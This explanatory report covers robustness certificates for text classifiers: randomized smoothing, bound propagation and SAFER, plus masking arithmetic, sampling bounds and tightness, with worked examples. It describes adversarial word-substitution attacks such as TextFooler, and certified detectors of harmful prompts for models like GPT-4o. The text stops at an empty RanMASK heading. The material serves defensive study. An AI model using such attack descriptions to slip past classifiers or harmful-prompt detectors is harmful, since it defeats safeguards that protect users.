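# Why robustness certificates for text classifiers are loose, and what checking meaning does to them

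## What does a robustness certificate for a text classifier promise?

A text classifier is a model that reads a text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier's label for a particular text will stay the same under any change of a given kind, up to a given size, such as replacing up to three words.

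Such proofs are needed because a small change in wording or spelling can change a classifier's answer. A sentiment classifier that uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the sentence "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" as positive, but labels it negative when "untouched" replaces "intact". This example comes from *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). In another example from the paper, the label of "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" flips when "expend" replaces "spend", or when a zero replaces the first "o" in "worthwhile". Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for such texts an attack. According to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), attacks often introduce words that were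 rare in the model's training data or that are relatively more common in texts of another class, which may partly explain why the label changes.

### Why surviving known attacks proves little

One way to test a defence is to attack it, and a standard tool for this is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score changes, then tries to replace words, starting with the most influential. For each word, it considers up to 50 near neighbours as replacements and keeps those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough by an automatic score. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, this cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

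If a developer retrains the model and TextFooler no longer succeeds, a different attack may still find a variant that works. TextFooler's greedy search sent BERT about 1,100 queries per IMDB review, which leaves nearly all the possible variants unexamined. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed at most eight substitutes per word, a much shorter list than TextFooler's, and still counted a median of 10^31 possible variants of an IMDB review.

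Results vary a great deal by attack. Zeng and colleagues ran three attacks on a news classifier whose training data included adversarial examples, a common defence called data augmentation. Its accuracy was 49.7% under DeepWordBug, which scrambles characters, 39.1% under BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose substitute words, and 23.7% under TextFooler. Testing with DeepWordBug alone would have made the model look twice as robust as testing with TextFooler. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) write in *CERT-ED* that later attacks have routinely broken earlier defences.

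Most defences are nevertheless empirical. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) divides defences into three main families: adversarial training, which accounts for most of the work; methods that detect or correct suspicious changes in the input; and certification. Only certification gives guarantees that cover attacks nobody has invented yet, provided that those attacks stay within the stated limit.

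### What the guarantee covers

A text's perturbation set contains every changed version of the text that the certificate covers. Researchers define this set in two main ways.

One way to define the allowed changes is to fix a list of substitutes for every word, as Jia and colleagues did, and let the attacker change as many words as he likes. The number of possible versions grows very fast with the length of the text. "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" has eight words; with eight substitutes for each, it has 9^8 versions, about 43 million. But an attacker need not keep to the list. TextFooler draws on up to 50 neighbours per word, and BERT-Attack generates its candidates during the attack, so a defender can rarely know the list in advance.

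The other way is to limit the number of words changed without restricting their replacements. Zeng and colleagues do this. Their certificate for two words covers any two replacements, including misspellings. Because the definition doesn't refer to meaning, the certificate covers replacing "intact" with "ruined" as well as with "untouched", although a reader would expect only the first replacement to change the label.

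Counting changes requires a distance between texts. The simplest is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words. "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" are at Hamming distance 2. This distance doesn't account for added or missing words, so a certificate that covers only replacements doesn't apply to a text with even one inserted word.

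Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, closes this gap. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, where each operation acts on a single token (a word or a piece of a word). Huang and colleagues give an example from spam detection in *CERT-ED*. An attack inserted two words into an email to get it past an unprotected model, but their defended model had a certificate for three edits on the same email, so it was provably safe from that attack. A certificate for three edits also covers every replacement of up to three words. Because a certificate for three replacements doesn't cover every combination of three edits, an edit certificate is stronger than a replacement certificate of the same size.

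The certified radius is the largest number of changes that the proof covers. If a text x has a certified radius of r, then f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x, where f is the classifier. The label may still be wrong, because a classifier that labelled every text positive would have an unlimited radius. Papers therefore usually report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. The classifier may also be robust beyond r. If the proof covers changes of up to two words, a change of three words might or might not flip the label. People call a certificate loose when the certified radius is well below the true radius, though the word has several senses in this literature.

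Overstating a classifier's robustness is a more serious error than understating it. A certificate is sound if it never claims more robustness than the classifier has, apart from a stated statistical error rate. This allowance is needed because many methods estimate probabilities from random samples, and a sample can be unrepresentative. Papers on text commonly set the rate, α, at 5%, which means that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning too large a radius for a given text. A method that returned a radius of zero for every text would be sound but useless, so the difficulty is in proving a large radius.

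### Two ways to certify

Randomized smoothing is now the more common method. The defender makes many noisy copies of the input by masking, deleting or replacing words at random. An ordinary model, called the base classifier, labels each copy, and the defender returns the majority label. The whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate smoothing with "I truly like this movie", which they treat as an attacker's version of "I really like the movie". They make five copies of the sentence and hide two of the five words at random in each. The base classifier labels "I … like … movie" positive and "I truly … this …" negative. Over the five copies it gives three positive votes, one negative and one neutral, so the smoothed classifier labels the sentence positive. In their experiments they used 1,000 copies to choose a label and 5,000 to certify it. The vote share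 is the probability that the base classifier gives a particular label to a noisy copy. The fraction of votes in the sample only estimates this probability, so for safety they calculate with the low end of a confidence interval.

The proof limits how many noisy copies the attacker can affect. Suppose the attacker changes one word. Whenever masking covers that word, the noisy copy of the changed text is identical to the corresponding copy of the original, so the base classifier must give both the same label. The label can differ only in copies where the changed word is visible. If masking hides 90% of the words, that is one copy in ten, so a label with 85% of the vote on the original text keeps at least 75% on the changed text and still wins. Each additional changed word lets the attacker affect more copies. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which the label's guaranteed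 share stays above one half.

The guarantee belongs to the smoothed classifier. The base model inside it may still flip on "untouched".

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the base classifier has to label damaged text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports the loss for a classifier that takes images and text together. With no noise on the images, random replacement across the whole text lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75.7% at a replacement rate of 10%, and to 32.4% at a rate of 25%. When replacement was limited to words at the end of the prompt, which an attacker might have appended, accuracy was still 88.8% at a rate of 50%.

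Bound propagation computes a range for the classifier's score instead of taking a vote. A neural network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding. Jia and colleagues draw the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and all its permitted substitutes. Then, layer by layer, they compute the lowest and highest value that every number could take, given the ranges from the layer before, until they have a range for the final score. If even the worst score in that range gives the right label, every text in the perturbation set gets that label, and they don't have to list the 10^31 variants. The range is usually wider than it needs to be, so the test can fail on a text where the model is robust.

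The two methods need different access to the model. Bound propagation requires the weights and a bounding rule for every operation in the network. Jia and colleagues derived these rules for several fairly small architectures and trained their models to keep the ranges narrow. On IMDB, these models reached 75% accuracy under adversarial word replacement, compared with 35% for models trained with data augmentation and 8% for models trained normally. Zeng and colleagues think the approach is hard to scale to networks as large as BERT.

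Smoothing needs only the classifier's answers, not access to its weights. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) stressed this advantage in *SAFER* when they brought smoothing to synonym replacement, and Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied it to ChatGPT-3.5 through the public interface. Many who use smoothing also fine-tune the base classifier on noisy text so that it votes more reliably, but the proof does not depend on this.

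### Noisy copies, attacked texts and "perturbed outputs"

Smoothing involves two sets of altered texts. The first contains the noisy copies that the defender makes and the base classifier votes on. The second, called the perturbation set, contains the texts that an attacker might submit, which the defender never has to generate. The two sets may contain different kinds of change. For example, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) creates noise by deletion alone, but its certificate also covers insertions and replacements. This works because random deletion often reduces two different texts to the same shorter one.

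Ye and colleagues distinguish noisy copies from attacked texts, but they use "perturbation set" for the words from which the defender draws the noise and "synonym set" for the attacker's options. In this report, "perturbation set" always refers to the attacker's options.

Wang and colleagues blame the looseness of earlier certificates on a "lack of semantic validation for perturbed outputs". Semantic validation checks that an altered text keeps the meaning of the original. The "perturbed outputs" are the noisy copies of the input, not the classifier's answers. This is clear from their method, which generates the copies, groups them by meaning, and discards those outside the largest group before counting the votes. Huang and colleagues use the phrase the same way in *AdaptDel*.

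### The usual test sets

Three collections of English text recur in this literature.

| Dataset | Content | Labels | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | single sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | about 19 words |
| AG News | news headlines with a short description | world, sports, business, science and technology | 38 to 43 words |
| IMDB | full film reviews | positive, negative | 215 to 231 words |

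The SST-2 figure follows from Zeng and colleagues' results, where a radius of one word is typically 5.26% of the sentence, or one word in 19. For the other two, the lower and upper values are averages from Jin and colleagues and from *CERT-ED*, which prepare and count the text slightly differently.

A longer text can have a larger share of its words masked and still be classified correctly. With 90% of the words masked, a typical SST-2 sentence keeps two words, an AG News item about four and an IMDB review more than twenty. At this masking rate, the smoothed classifier of Zeng and colleagues was right on 91.1% of AG News items but only 49.6% of SST-2 sentences, which is no better than chance. Heavy masking hides an attacker's changes, so short texts that can't be classified under it get a small radius. The best median radius Zeng and colleagues report is five words on AG News and two on SST-2.

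A long text can still have a small radius. At a masking or deletion rate of 90%, Huang and colleagues found in *CERT-ED* a median radius of six on a set of emails for spam detection and only two on IMDB, although the two datasets have almost the same average text length. They remark that a judgement of sentiment can depend on whether a single word, such as "not", is present.

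## What makes a certified bound loose?

A certified radius of two words looks small for a film review of more than 200 words. A radius this small can have any of five causes, and "loose" could refer to any of them.

| Cause of a small radius | Slack in the proof? | Could a check of meaning affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof uses little information about the model | yes | no |
| The proof bounds a larger set than the intended perturbation set | yes | yes, if the check narrows the set that the proof bounds |
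| The defender estimates vote shares from a finite sample | yes | only for the worse, if the check discards copies and leaves fewer votes |
| The base classifier often mislabels noisy copies | no | yes, if the check removes copies that attract wrong votes |
| The perturbation set includes texts whose true label differs | no | yes, if the check removes those texts from the set |

Slack in the proof means the classifier is more robust than the certificate guarantees, so a better proof or a larger sample could raise the certified radius without changing the classifier. The last two causes would remain even with a perfect proof.

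A check of meaning could be applied to the noisy copies or to the perturbation set, which contains the texts an attacker might submit. Checking the noisy copies might raise the vote share. Checking the perturbation set would shrink it, which would change what the certificate guarantees. Neither check adds information about the model to the proof. When Wang and colleagues call earlier bounds loose, they are referring to the votes, not to slack in the proof. Their theorem assumes that grouping the noisy copies by meaning raises the top label's vote share.

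### The worst classifier that fits the votes

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the standard smoothing bounds depend only on the vote share at the original input and the size of the change. Many base classifiers would produce the same vote share, and a sound proof has to hold for the least robust of them.

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find this worst case when an attacker can change a limited number of discrete features. Suppose, for example, that the vocabulary has four words, and the noise keeps each word with probability 70% or replaces it with one of the other three, each with probability 10%. The attacker changes "good" to "fine" at one position and leaves the rest of the text the same, so only that position matters.

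| Word in the noisy copy | Probability for the original text | Probability for the changed text | Changed ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 70% | 10% | 1/7 |
| poor | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| dull | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| fine | 10% | 70% | 7 |

Suppose the positive label gets 95% of the votes on the original text. The worst base classifier with that share assigns the positive label first to the copies with the lowest ratio in the last column, because their share falls most after the change. Copies with "good" supply 70 points of the original vote but only 10 of the new one. Copies with "poor" or "dull" supply 20 points of both. The last 5 points have to come from copies with "fine", which are seven times as common after the change, so those 5 points become 35. The positive label therefore keeps at least 10 + 20 + 35 = 65% of the vote and still wins. Every other one-word change gives the same four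 rows with different words, so this calculation covers them all.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe this as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best items to fill a bag of fixed capacity. Each noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original text and whose value is its probability under the changed text. The chosen items are the copies that get the label, so their total weight must equal the vote share, and the aim is to minimize their total value. If items can be split, taking those with the lowest ratio of value to weight first gives the exact answer.

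The bound of 65% is black-box tight, meaning that nobody can prove a higher one from the 95% vote share alone. The classifier in the example has that vote share and falls to exactly 65%. It would be an absurd sentiment classifier, since it labels every copy with "poor" or "dull" positive and rejects half of those with "fine", but knowing only the vote share isn't enough to rule it out.

A cruder proof could give a looser bound than this. The attacker's change moves 60 points of probability from copies with "good" to copies with "fine". Subtracting all 60 from the vote share gives a guarantee of only 35%, which is sound but too low for a certificate. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, separates the two sources of looseness: using only part of the information in the votes, and replacing the exact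 worst case with an upper bound that is easier to compute.

With a realistic vocabulary, the advantage of sorting over subtraction nearly disappears. If the noise in the example drew replacements from 50,000 words, each particular replacement would be so rare that the worst classifier could reject every copy with "fine" and lose almost none of its original vote share. The guarantee would fall to about 25%, the same as for masking 30% of the words. Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement gives a radius at least as large as masking does with the same vote share and noise rate, for any practical noise rate, and that the two guarantees converge as the vocabulary grows.

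More information can improve the bound. If the base classifier returns a definite label for each copy, the items can't be split, and the bound is at least as good. But the exact calculation can take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. With more than two labels, knowing the runner-up's share also helps. Suppose the top label has 60% of the vote, the runner-up has 20%, and a change can shift any share by at most 15 points. The top label could fall to 45%, which fails a test that requires a majority, but the runner-up can reach only 35%, so the top label still wins.

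### SAFER: a tight bound for synonyms

Ye and colleagues proved black-box tightness for an attacker who replaces words with synonyms. In SAFER, two words count as synonyms if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, meaning the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The defender uses a wider list of replacements for each word, made up of the K closest words among all those connected to that word by a chain of synonyms, with K = 100 by default. To make a noisy copy of a text, the defender replaces every word with a random choice from its list.

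The certificate depends on how much the noise lists of synonyms overlap. Suppose "intact" and "untouched" each have a list of 100 words and have 90 of them in common. Their overlap, q, is then 0.9. If the attacker changes up to R words, the vote share of any label can shift by at most

1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

where the q's are the R smallest overlaps in the text, and each is the overlap with that word's least favourable synonym. With two overlaps of 0.9, the shift is at most 1 − 0.81, or 19 points. A label with 75% of the vote therefore keeps at least 56%. A third such word raises the possible shift to 27 points and lowers the guarantee to 48%, so the certificate for a two-label task stops at two words.

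Their Theorem 2 shows that this bound cannot be improved from the vote shares alone, because a base classifier can be constructed that attains it. In the example, 19% of the original's noisy copies could not have come from the changed text. The constructed classifier labels all of these positive, along with enough of the shared copies to bring the total to 75%. It gives a negative label to every copy that only the changed text can produce. The positive share for the changed text is then exactly 56%. (The printed proof has a minor slip at one point, where it takes the intersection of two sets instead of their union.) Sorting by ratio gives the same answer, because every copy of the original is either equally likely under the changed text or impossible.

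A black-box tight bound can still give a strong guarantee. Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in a review at once. If each of 200 words had an overlap of 0.99, the vote could shift by 87 points and no certificate would be possible. The method works because many overlaps are exactly 1. When a chain of synonyms connects a group of at most 100 words, they all share one noise list, so swapping one for another does not affect the noisy copies.

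With a small convolutional network as the base classifier, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 81.2% on IMDB, compared with 79.7% for the bound propagation of Jia and colleagues. On Amazon product reviews with five labels, SAFER reached 24.9%, compared with 14.0%. With BERT as the base classifier, SAFER reached 87.4% on IMDB.

### The perfect certificate for the actual model

The real classifier may be less fragile than the one constructed for Theorem 2. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) measure the gap between the certified bound and what they call the perfect certificate, which is the lowest vote share that the actual smoothed classifier gives the label anywhere in the perturbation set. In the SAFER example, the guaranteed share was 56%. If the lowest real share across all allowed two-word changes were 74%, the bound would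 be 18 points too low.

The underestimate can be very large. Ettedgui and colleagues analysed a classifier of continuous inputs with a cone-shaped boundary between its two labels. When the boundary is sharply curved, the difference between the perfect and the black-box vote share approaches 1, the largest possible value, as the number of input dimensions grows. The standard certificate then guarantees almost nothing, even though the perfect vote share is close to 1.

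They also tested real image classifiers trained on noisy data. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the vote share rose when they widened the noise slightly. They proved that the standard certificate can't be optimal at such points. The result doesn't show how far the certified radius was from the true one.

They propose measuring the votes under several noise distributions when computing the certificate. Each new measurement rules out some of the base classifiers that fitted the earlier measurements, so the worst remaining classifier is less bad. The classifier being certified still uses its original noise, so its accuracy doesn't fall. With enough distributions, the bound comes as close as desired to the perfect certificate. However, the number of distributions needed in the general proof grows exponentially with the input dimension, and they left a practical implementation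 to later work. Their proofs cover continuous inputs, so the size of the gap for text remains an open question.

Facts about the type of model can also tighten a bound. Lee and colleagues obtained tighter guarantees by assuming the base classifier was a decision tree, which reaches a label through a sequence of simple tests. Knowing that a noisy text kept its meaning gives no comparable information about how a model behaves on other texts.

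### Larger sets and finite samples

Bound propagation uses the model's internal computations, but it usually covers more than the intended set of inputs. The box around a word and its synonyms also contains points that correspond to no word. The bound also loosens when the calculation treats related numbers as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the range of each term allows anything from −1 to 1. These errors can accumulate over the layers of a network.

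A developer can cause a similar mismatch by choosing the wrong certificate. If synonyms are the only concern, a certificate for arbitrary replacements covers far more than necessary, so its radius may be smaller. SAFER could allow changes to every word because it restricted what each word could become. A list of permitted synonyms is already a rough check of meaning, but it restricts the attacker's options, not the defender's copies.

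Sampling adds slack because the defender has to allow for an unrepresentative sample. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 noisy copies and an error rate of 1%. For two labels, their formula requires the measured lead over the runner-up to exceed the usual threshold by 4.6 points. With only 500 copies, the allowance would be 14.6 points.

More samples reduce this slack but can't remove it. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for the vote share at 99% confidence is 99.954%. With a million unanimous copies, it is 99.9995%. This small difference affected the radii that Chen and colleagues certified for detectors that flag harmful prompts. When they recalculated their results as if they had drawn 10,000 copies instead of a million, the mean radius fell from 1.64 to 1.39 words for masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 for random replacement.

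### When a better proof would not help

SAFER's noise lists show how weak votes limit a certificate. Longer lists overlap more, which reduces the effect of an attack, but they also put less suitable words into the noisy copies. Ye and colleagues varied the length of the lists on IMDB:

| Maximum length of noise list (K) | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
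| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With K = 1,000, certified accuracy is only 2.4 points below the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy of 67.5%. Even a perfect certificate could not raise it above that, because the classifier gets the other reviews wrong without any attack. At K = 20 the gap is 23 points, so a perfect certificate might raise certified accuracy much more.

The true label can also change within the perturbation set, as when "ruined" replaces "intact" in the earlier example sentence. If a classifier labels both sentences correctly, its true radius on the original is zero under arbitrary replacement. A certificate for one word would be undesirable here because it would prove that the classifier mislabels the second sentence.

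Chen and colleagues tried to measure both limits for their detectors. They annotated each harmful prompt with the smallest number of words whose removal would eliminate its harmful meaning. If that number is three, the correct label stays the same after any two changes, but not after every set of three. They call the resulting limit the Human Bound. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, it averaged 2.12 words. A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 under random replacement, so the radius could not grow much before it included prompts that were no longer harmful.

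Noise also limits the certified radius, because it sometimes hides all the words that make a prompt harmful. Suppose there are two such words and the noise alters each independently with probability 25%. It alters both in 6.25% of the noisy copies, so even an ideal base classifier can recognise the harm in at most 93.75%. Computing the certificate with this maximum vote share gives an upper bound on the radius, which Chen and colleagues call the Bayesian Bound.

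They compared the two limits with certificates for a detector based on Llama-3-8B, a smaller open model. To see the effect of length, they repeated each prompt up to five times. The figures below are average numbers of words for random replacement at a rate of 25%.

| Times the prompt appears | Certified radius | Ceiling with the best possible votes | Human Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
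| 2 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

For single prompts, better votes could almost double the radius. When the prompt is repeated five times, they could add only about 1.3 words, although the certificate is eight words short of the Human Bound. The noise almost never hides every copy of the harmful words in a prompt this long, so the best possible vote share is nearly 100%. Even then, the black-box proof cannot certify a radius above about eight words at this noise rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that tighter certificates for long texts may need information about the network beyond the vote share. A meaning check that only improved the votes would not provide that information.

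These figures depend on the authors' annotations and on an unusually low threshold. The detector flags a prompt if its average score over the noisy copies reaches 0.000046, equivalent to a positive vote on about one copy in 22,000. In a separate test on six configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the mean radius to zero. The radii therefore can't be compared directly with those of classifiers that need a majority.

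### Bracketing the true radius

Judging how loose a certificate is requires some idea of the true radius. The certificate gives a lower bound on that radius, and any change that flips the label gives an upper bound. For example, if someone finds three replacements that flip the label, the true radius is at most two. If the certificate also covers two replacements, the true radius is exactly two and the certificate is tight.

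*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) computes lower and upper bounds on the "maximal safe radius" of ordinary, unsmoothed classifiers and gradually tightens them. It defines this radius as the smallest number of replacements that changes the label. A value of three therefore means that any two replacements are safe, which is a certified radius of two in this report's terms.

The program first tries every permitted synonym for each eligible word, one word at a time. If no single replacement flips the label, it looks for an upper bound by adding the most damaging replacements until the label flips, then restoring any words that didn't need to be replaced. It then tests all pairs of replacements, all triples and so on. The lower bound rises with each completed round, and the search ends when the two bounds meet. If the user stops the program early, the two bounds still give a valid range.

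The computation needed for exhaustive search grows quickly with the number of words replaced. With 20 eligible words and 20 synonyms for each, there are 400 single replacements, 76,000 pairs and about 9.1 million triples. Sun and Ruan therefore capped the texts at 50 or 100 tokens and the lists at 20 or 50 synonyms, depending on the dataset. Searching with a smoothed classifier would take far more computation, because every variant would need its own sample of noisy copies.

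They ran the search on 1,000 sentences with BERT, which classified almost 900 of them correctly. The bounds met for more than 850 of these by the end of the second round. The program's stopping rule implies that the nearest label change for those sentences was at most two replacements away, so the unprotected model could safely tolerate at most one.

The upper bounds were also lower on average than those from six existing attacks. After the first round, the average for BERT was 1.57 replacements on short film-review sentences and 4.50 on shortened IMDB reviews, compared with 3.15 and 15.55 for TextFooler. These averages include only successful attacks, so they may cover different texts for different methods.

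For one Yelp review and a convolutional network, the lower and upper bounds were 1 and 9 replacements after the first round and met at 3 after the third. The first lower bound was two too low and the first upper bound six too high, so most of the original gap came from the failure to find a smaller successful change.

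## How much radius does random masking lose?

The certificate for random masking rests on a short counting argument, so we can see where it loses radius. Levine and Feizi (2019) worked out the argument for images, masking pixels rather than words, in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Zeng and colleagues adapted it to text as RanMASK.

### Counting the copies an attacker can affect

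Suppose a text has n words, and each noisy copy shows s of them at random and masks the rest. An attacker changes d words. There are C(n, s) possible sets of visible words, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to pick s items out of n. Of these sets, C(n − d, s) contain only words that the attacker left alone. The overlap probability, Δ, is the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word:

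Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

As in the one-word case, copies in which the mask covers every changed word are identical for both texts, so they get the same label. The other copies make up a fraction Δ of the total. At worst, the classifier gives a particular label to all of these copies for the original text and to none of them for the changed text, so that label's vote share can fall by at most Δ. By the same reasoning, it can rise by at most Δ.

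With two labels, the certificate covers d changes as long as

vote share − Δ > 0.5

This bound is black-box tight, so no better one follows from the vote share alone.

### A 20-word text with two visible words

If each copy of a 20-word text shows two words, there are 190 possible pairs. When the attacker changes one word, 171 pairs avoid it and 19 include it, so Δ, the fraction that include it, is 19/190 = 0.1. The table lists the same calculation for other cases.

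| Words changed (d) | Pairs with no changed word | Δ | Vote share must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 153 | 0.195 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 136 | 0.284 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.368 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 105 | 0.447 | 0.947 |
| 6 | 91 | 0.521 | not possible |

A vote share of 0.85 certifies three words, since changing three words leaves at least 0.85 − 0.284 = 0.566, while changing four could leave only 0.85 − 0.368 = 0.482, which is less than half. A vote share of 0.95 certifies five words, by a very small margin. Even a vote share of 1.0 certifies only five, because an attacker who changes six words can affect more than half of the copies. Raising a text's vote share from 0.85 to 1.0 would therefore add only two words to its radius.

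Much of the loss comes from counting every affected copy as a lost vote. With three changed words, 54 of the 190 pairs contain at least one of them. Of those 54 pairs, 51 also contain an original word, and only three consist entirely of changed words. Zeng and colleagues designed RanMASK around the observation that a few changed words left unmasked often fail to fool the base classifier. If that holds for a given text, the real vote share falls by much less than 0.284, but the basic proof cannot take this into account.

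With more than two labels, the runner-up's share can again extend the radius. The rule that Levine and Feizi give for this case requires that

top share − Δ > runner-up share + Δ

Suppose the top label has 0.70 of the vote and three others have 0.10 each. In the 20-word example, the majority rule certifies two words. The runner-up rule certifies three, because the top label keeps at least 0.416 of the vote and no other label can exceed 0.384. However, the runner-up rule requires the defender to estimate several vote shares at once and allow for an error in any of them, which can cancel the gain when there are many labels.

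### What heavier masking buys

For a single changed word, Δ is s/n, the fraction of words that stay visible. Certifying even one replacement therefore requires masking more than half of the text. The next table shows the ceiling for different numbers of visible words in the same 20-word text.

| Visible words (s) | Share of words masked | Largest possible radius | Vote share needed for two words |
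|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9 | above 0.600 |
| 2 | 90% | 5 | above 0.695 |
| 3 | 85% | 3 | above 0.784 |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | above 0.868 |
| 6 | 70% | 1 | not possible |
| 10 | 50% | 0 | not possible |

Heavier masking raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it also makes the masked copies harder to label. Suppose the base classifier achieves a vote share of 0.95 with four visible words, which certifies a radius of two. With two visible words, the radius is still two if the vote share drops to 0.75, but it falls to one if the share drops to 0.65. The radius increases only if the share stays above 0.784.

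Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each. The median certified radius was three pixels with 20 pixels visible, eight with 40 or 45, and four with 100. Accuracy kept rising over that range, from 90.3% to 98.8%. Once the base classifier labels nearly all the copies correctly, showing more pixels adds few correct votes but lets the attacker's changes appear in more copies.

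Sentiment is a hard case for masking. Zeng and colleagues describe a text made of neutral words and one positive word, "love". If the mask covers less than half of the text, most copies still contain "love" and the majority vote is right. But a one-word certificate requires masking more than half, and then most copies contain no evidence of sentiment.

Under Chen and colleagues' theorem, random replacement has the advantage over masking when both give the same vote share, but the vote shares usually differ. A masked copy carries more information about the original because, unlike random replacement, it shows which values are missing. For large colour images with about 10% of the values kept, Levine and Feizi estimated that a masked copy carried about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with 51,000 for random replacement, under the simplifying assumption that all images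 are equally likely. Their median radius with masking was eight pixels on MNIST, compared with four for Lee and colleagues' random replacement method. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the medians were 16 pixels with masking and one with random replacement.

The advantage was much smaller for the harmful-prompt detectors that Chen and colleagues tested. At a masking or replacement rate of 10%, the average radius for Llama-3-8B was 1.82 words under masking and 1.54 under replacement. For GPT-4o it was 2.00 and 2.02. Those detectors could certify words at such a low masking rate only because their decision threshold was close to zero.

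### Masking each word independently

A defender can mask each word independently with probability m instead of fixing the number of visible words. All d changed words are then hidden with probability m^d, so the vote share can fall by at most 1 − m^d. Chen and colleagues use this form, which is easier to calculate and does not depend on the length of the text.

With m = 0.9, a copy of a 20-word text shows two words on average. The maximum falls for one to seven changed words are 0.100, 0.190, 0.271, 0.344, 0.410, 0.469 and 0.522. These values are slightly lower than those in the first table, and the ceiling rises from five words to six. A vote share of 0.85 now certifies four words, though only just. Independent masking gives this gain because it sometimes shows several changed words in the same copy, so more of the other copies show none.

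When each word is masked independently with probability 0.9, about 12% of the copies of a 20-word text show no words (0.9^20 = 0.122). These blank copies look the same for every 20-word text, so the base classifier has to give them all one label. A text with the other label can never have a vote share above 0.878, which limits its radius to four words. Fixing the number of visible words at two avoids blank copies.

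Under either form of masking, the amount of text the masks hide limits the guarantee, even when the votes are unanimous. If words are instead replaced at random from the whole vocabulary, any text could be a noisy copy of any other text of the same length. In theory, a vote share of exactly 1 would therefore guarantee the label for every text of that length, but no finite sample can establish that the share is exactly 1.

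### What sampling costs

A 20-word text with two visible words has only 190 possible copies, so a defender could label every one. The number of copies quickly becomes too large for longer texts, so defenders have to sample. They usually take the Clopper-Pearson lower bound as a cautious estimate of the vote share.

Suppose 850 of 1,000 copies vote for the label. The method finds the vote share at which 850 or more votes would occur only 5% of the time. That share is about 0.830, the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters 850 and 151. Any smaller share would make the observed result even less likely, so the defender uses 0.830 in place of 0.85. The certificate still covers three words, because 0.830 − 0.284 = 0.546. It would not have covered a fourth word even with 0.85.

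With 85 votes from a sample of 100 copies, the certified radius would shrink by a word, because the lower bound would be about 0.778, just under the 0.784 needed for three changes. The loss also depends on how close the vote share is to a threshold. With 950 votes out of 1,000, the bound is 0.937, which certifies four words instead of five. Even 9,500 out of 10,000 would fall slightly short of five, although 95,000 out of 100,000 would be enough. Sampling can thus reduce the radius by a word for texts that only just pass the test, but it leaves most of the others unchanged. Levine and Feizi repeated their best MNIST and ImageNet certifications with ten times as many copies and an error rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, and both median radii stayed the same.

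The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact probabilities of each possible count. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate intervals can overestimate the radius when samples are small or vote shares are extreme. For example, when all 1,000 copies agree, a common approximation based on the normal curve gives a margin of error of zero, which puts the lower bound on the vote share at 1. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0.997. This bound is more cautious than necessary, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes a randomized version that removes the excess caution.

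This analysis applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, whose label depends on the true vote shares. A deployed system estimates those shares from a random sample of masked copies each time it receives a text, so it can still get a close vote wrong. Levine and Feizi let the system abstain when the votes are too close to tell which label leads.

### RanMASK

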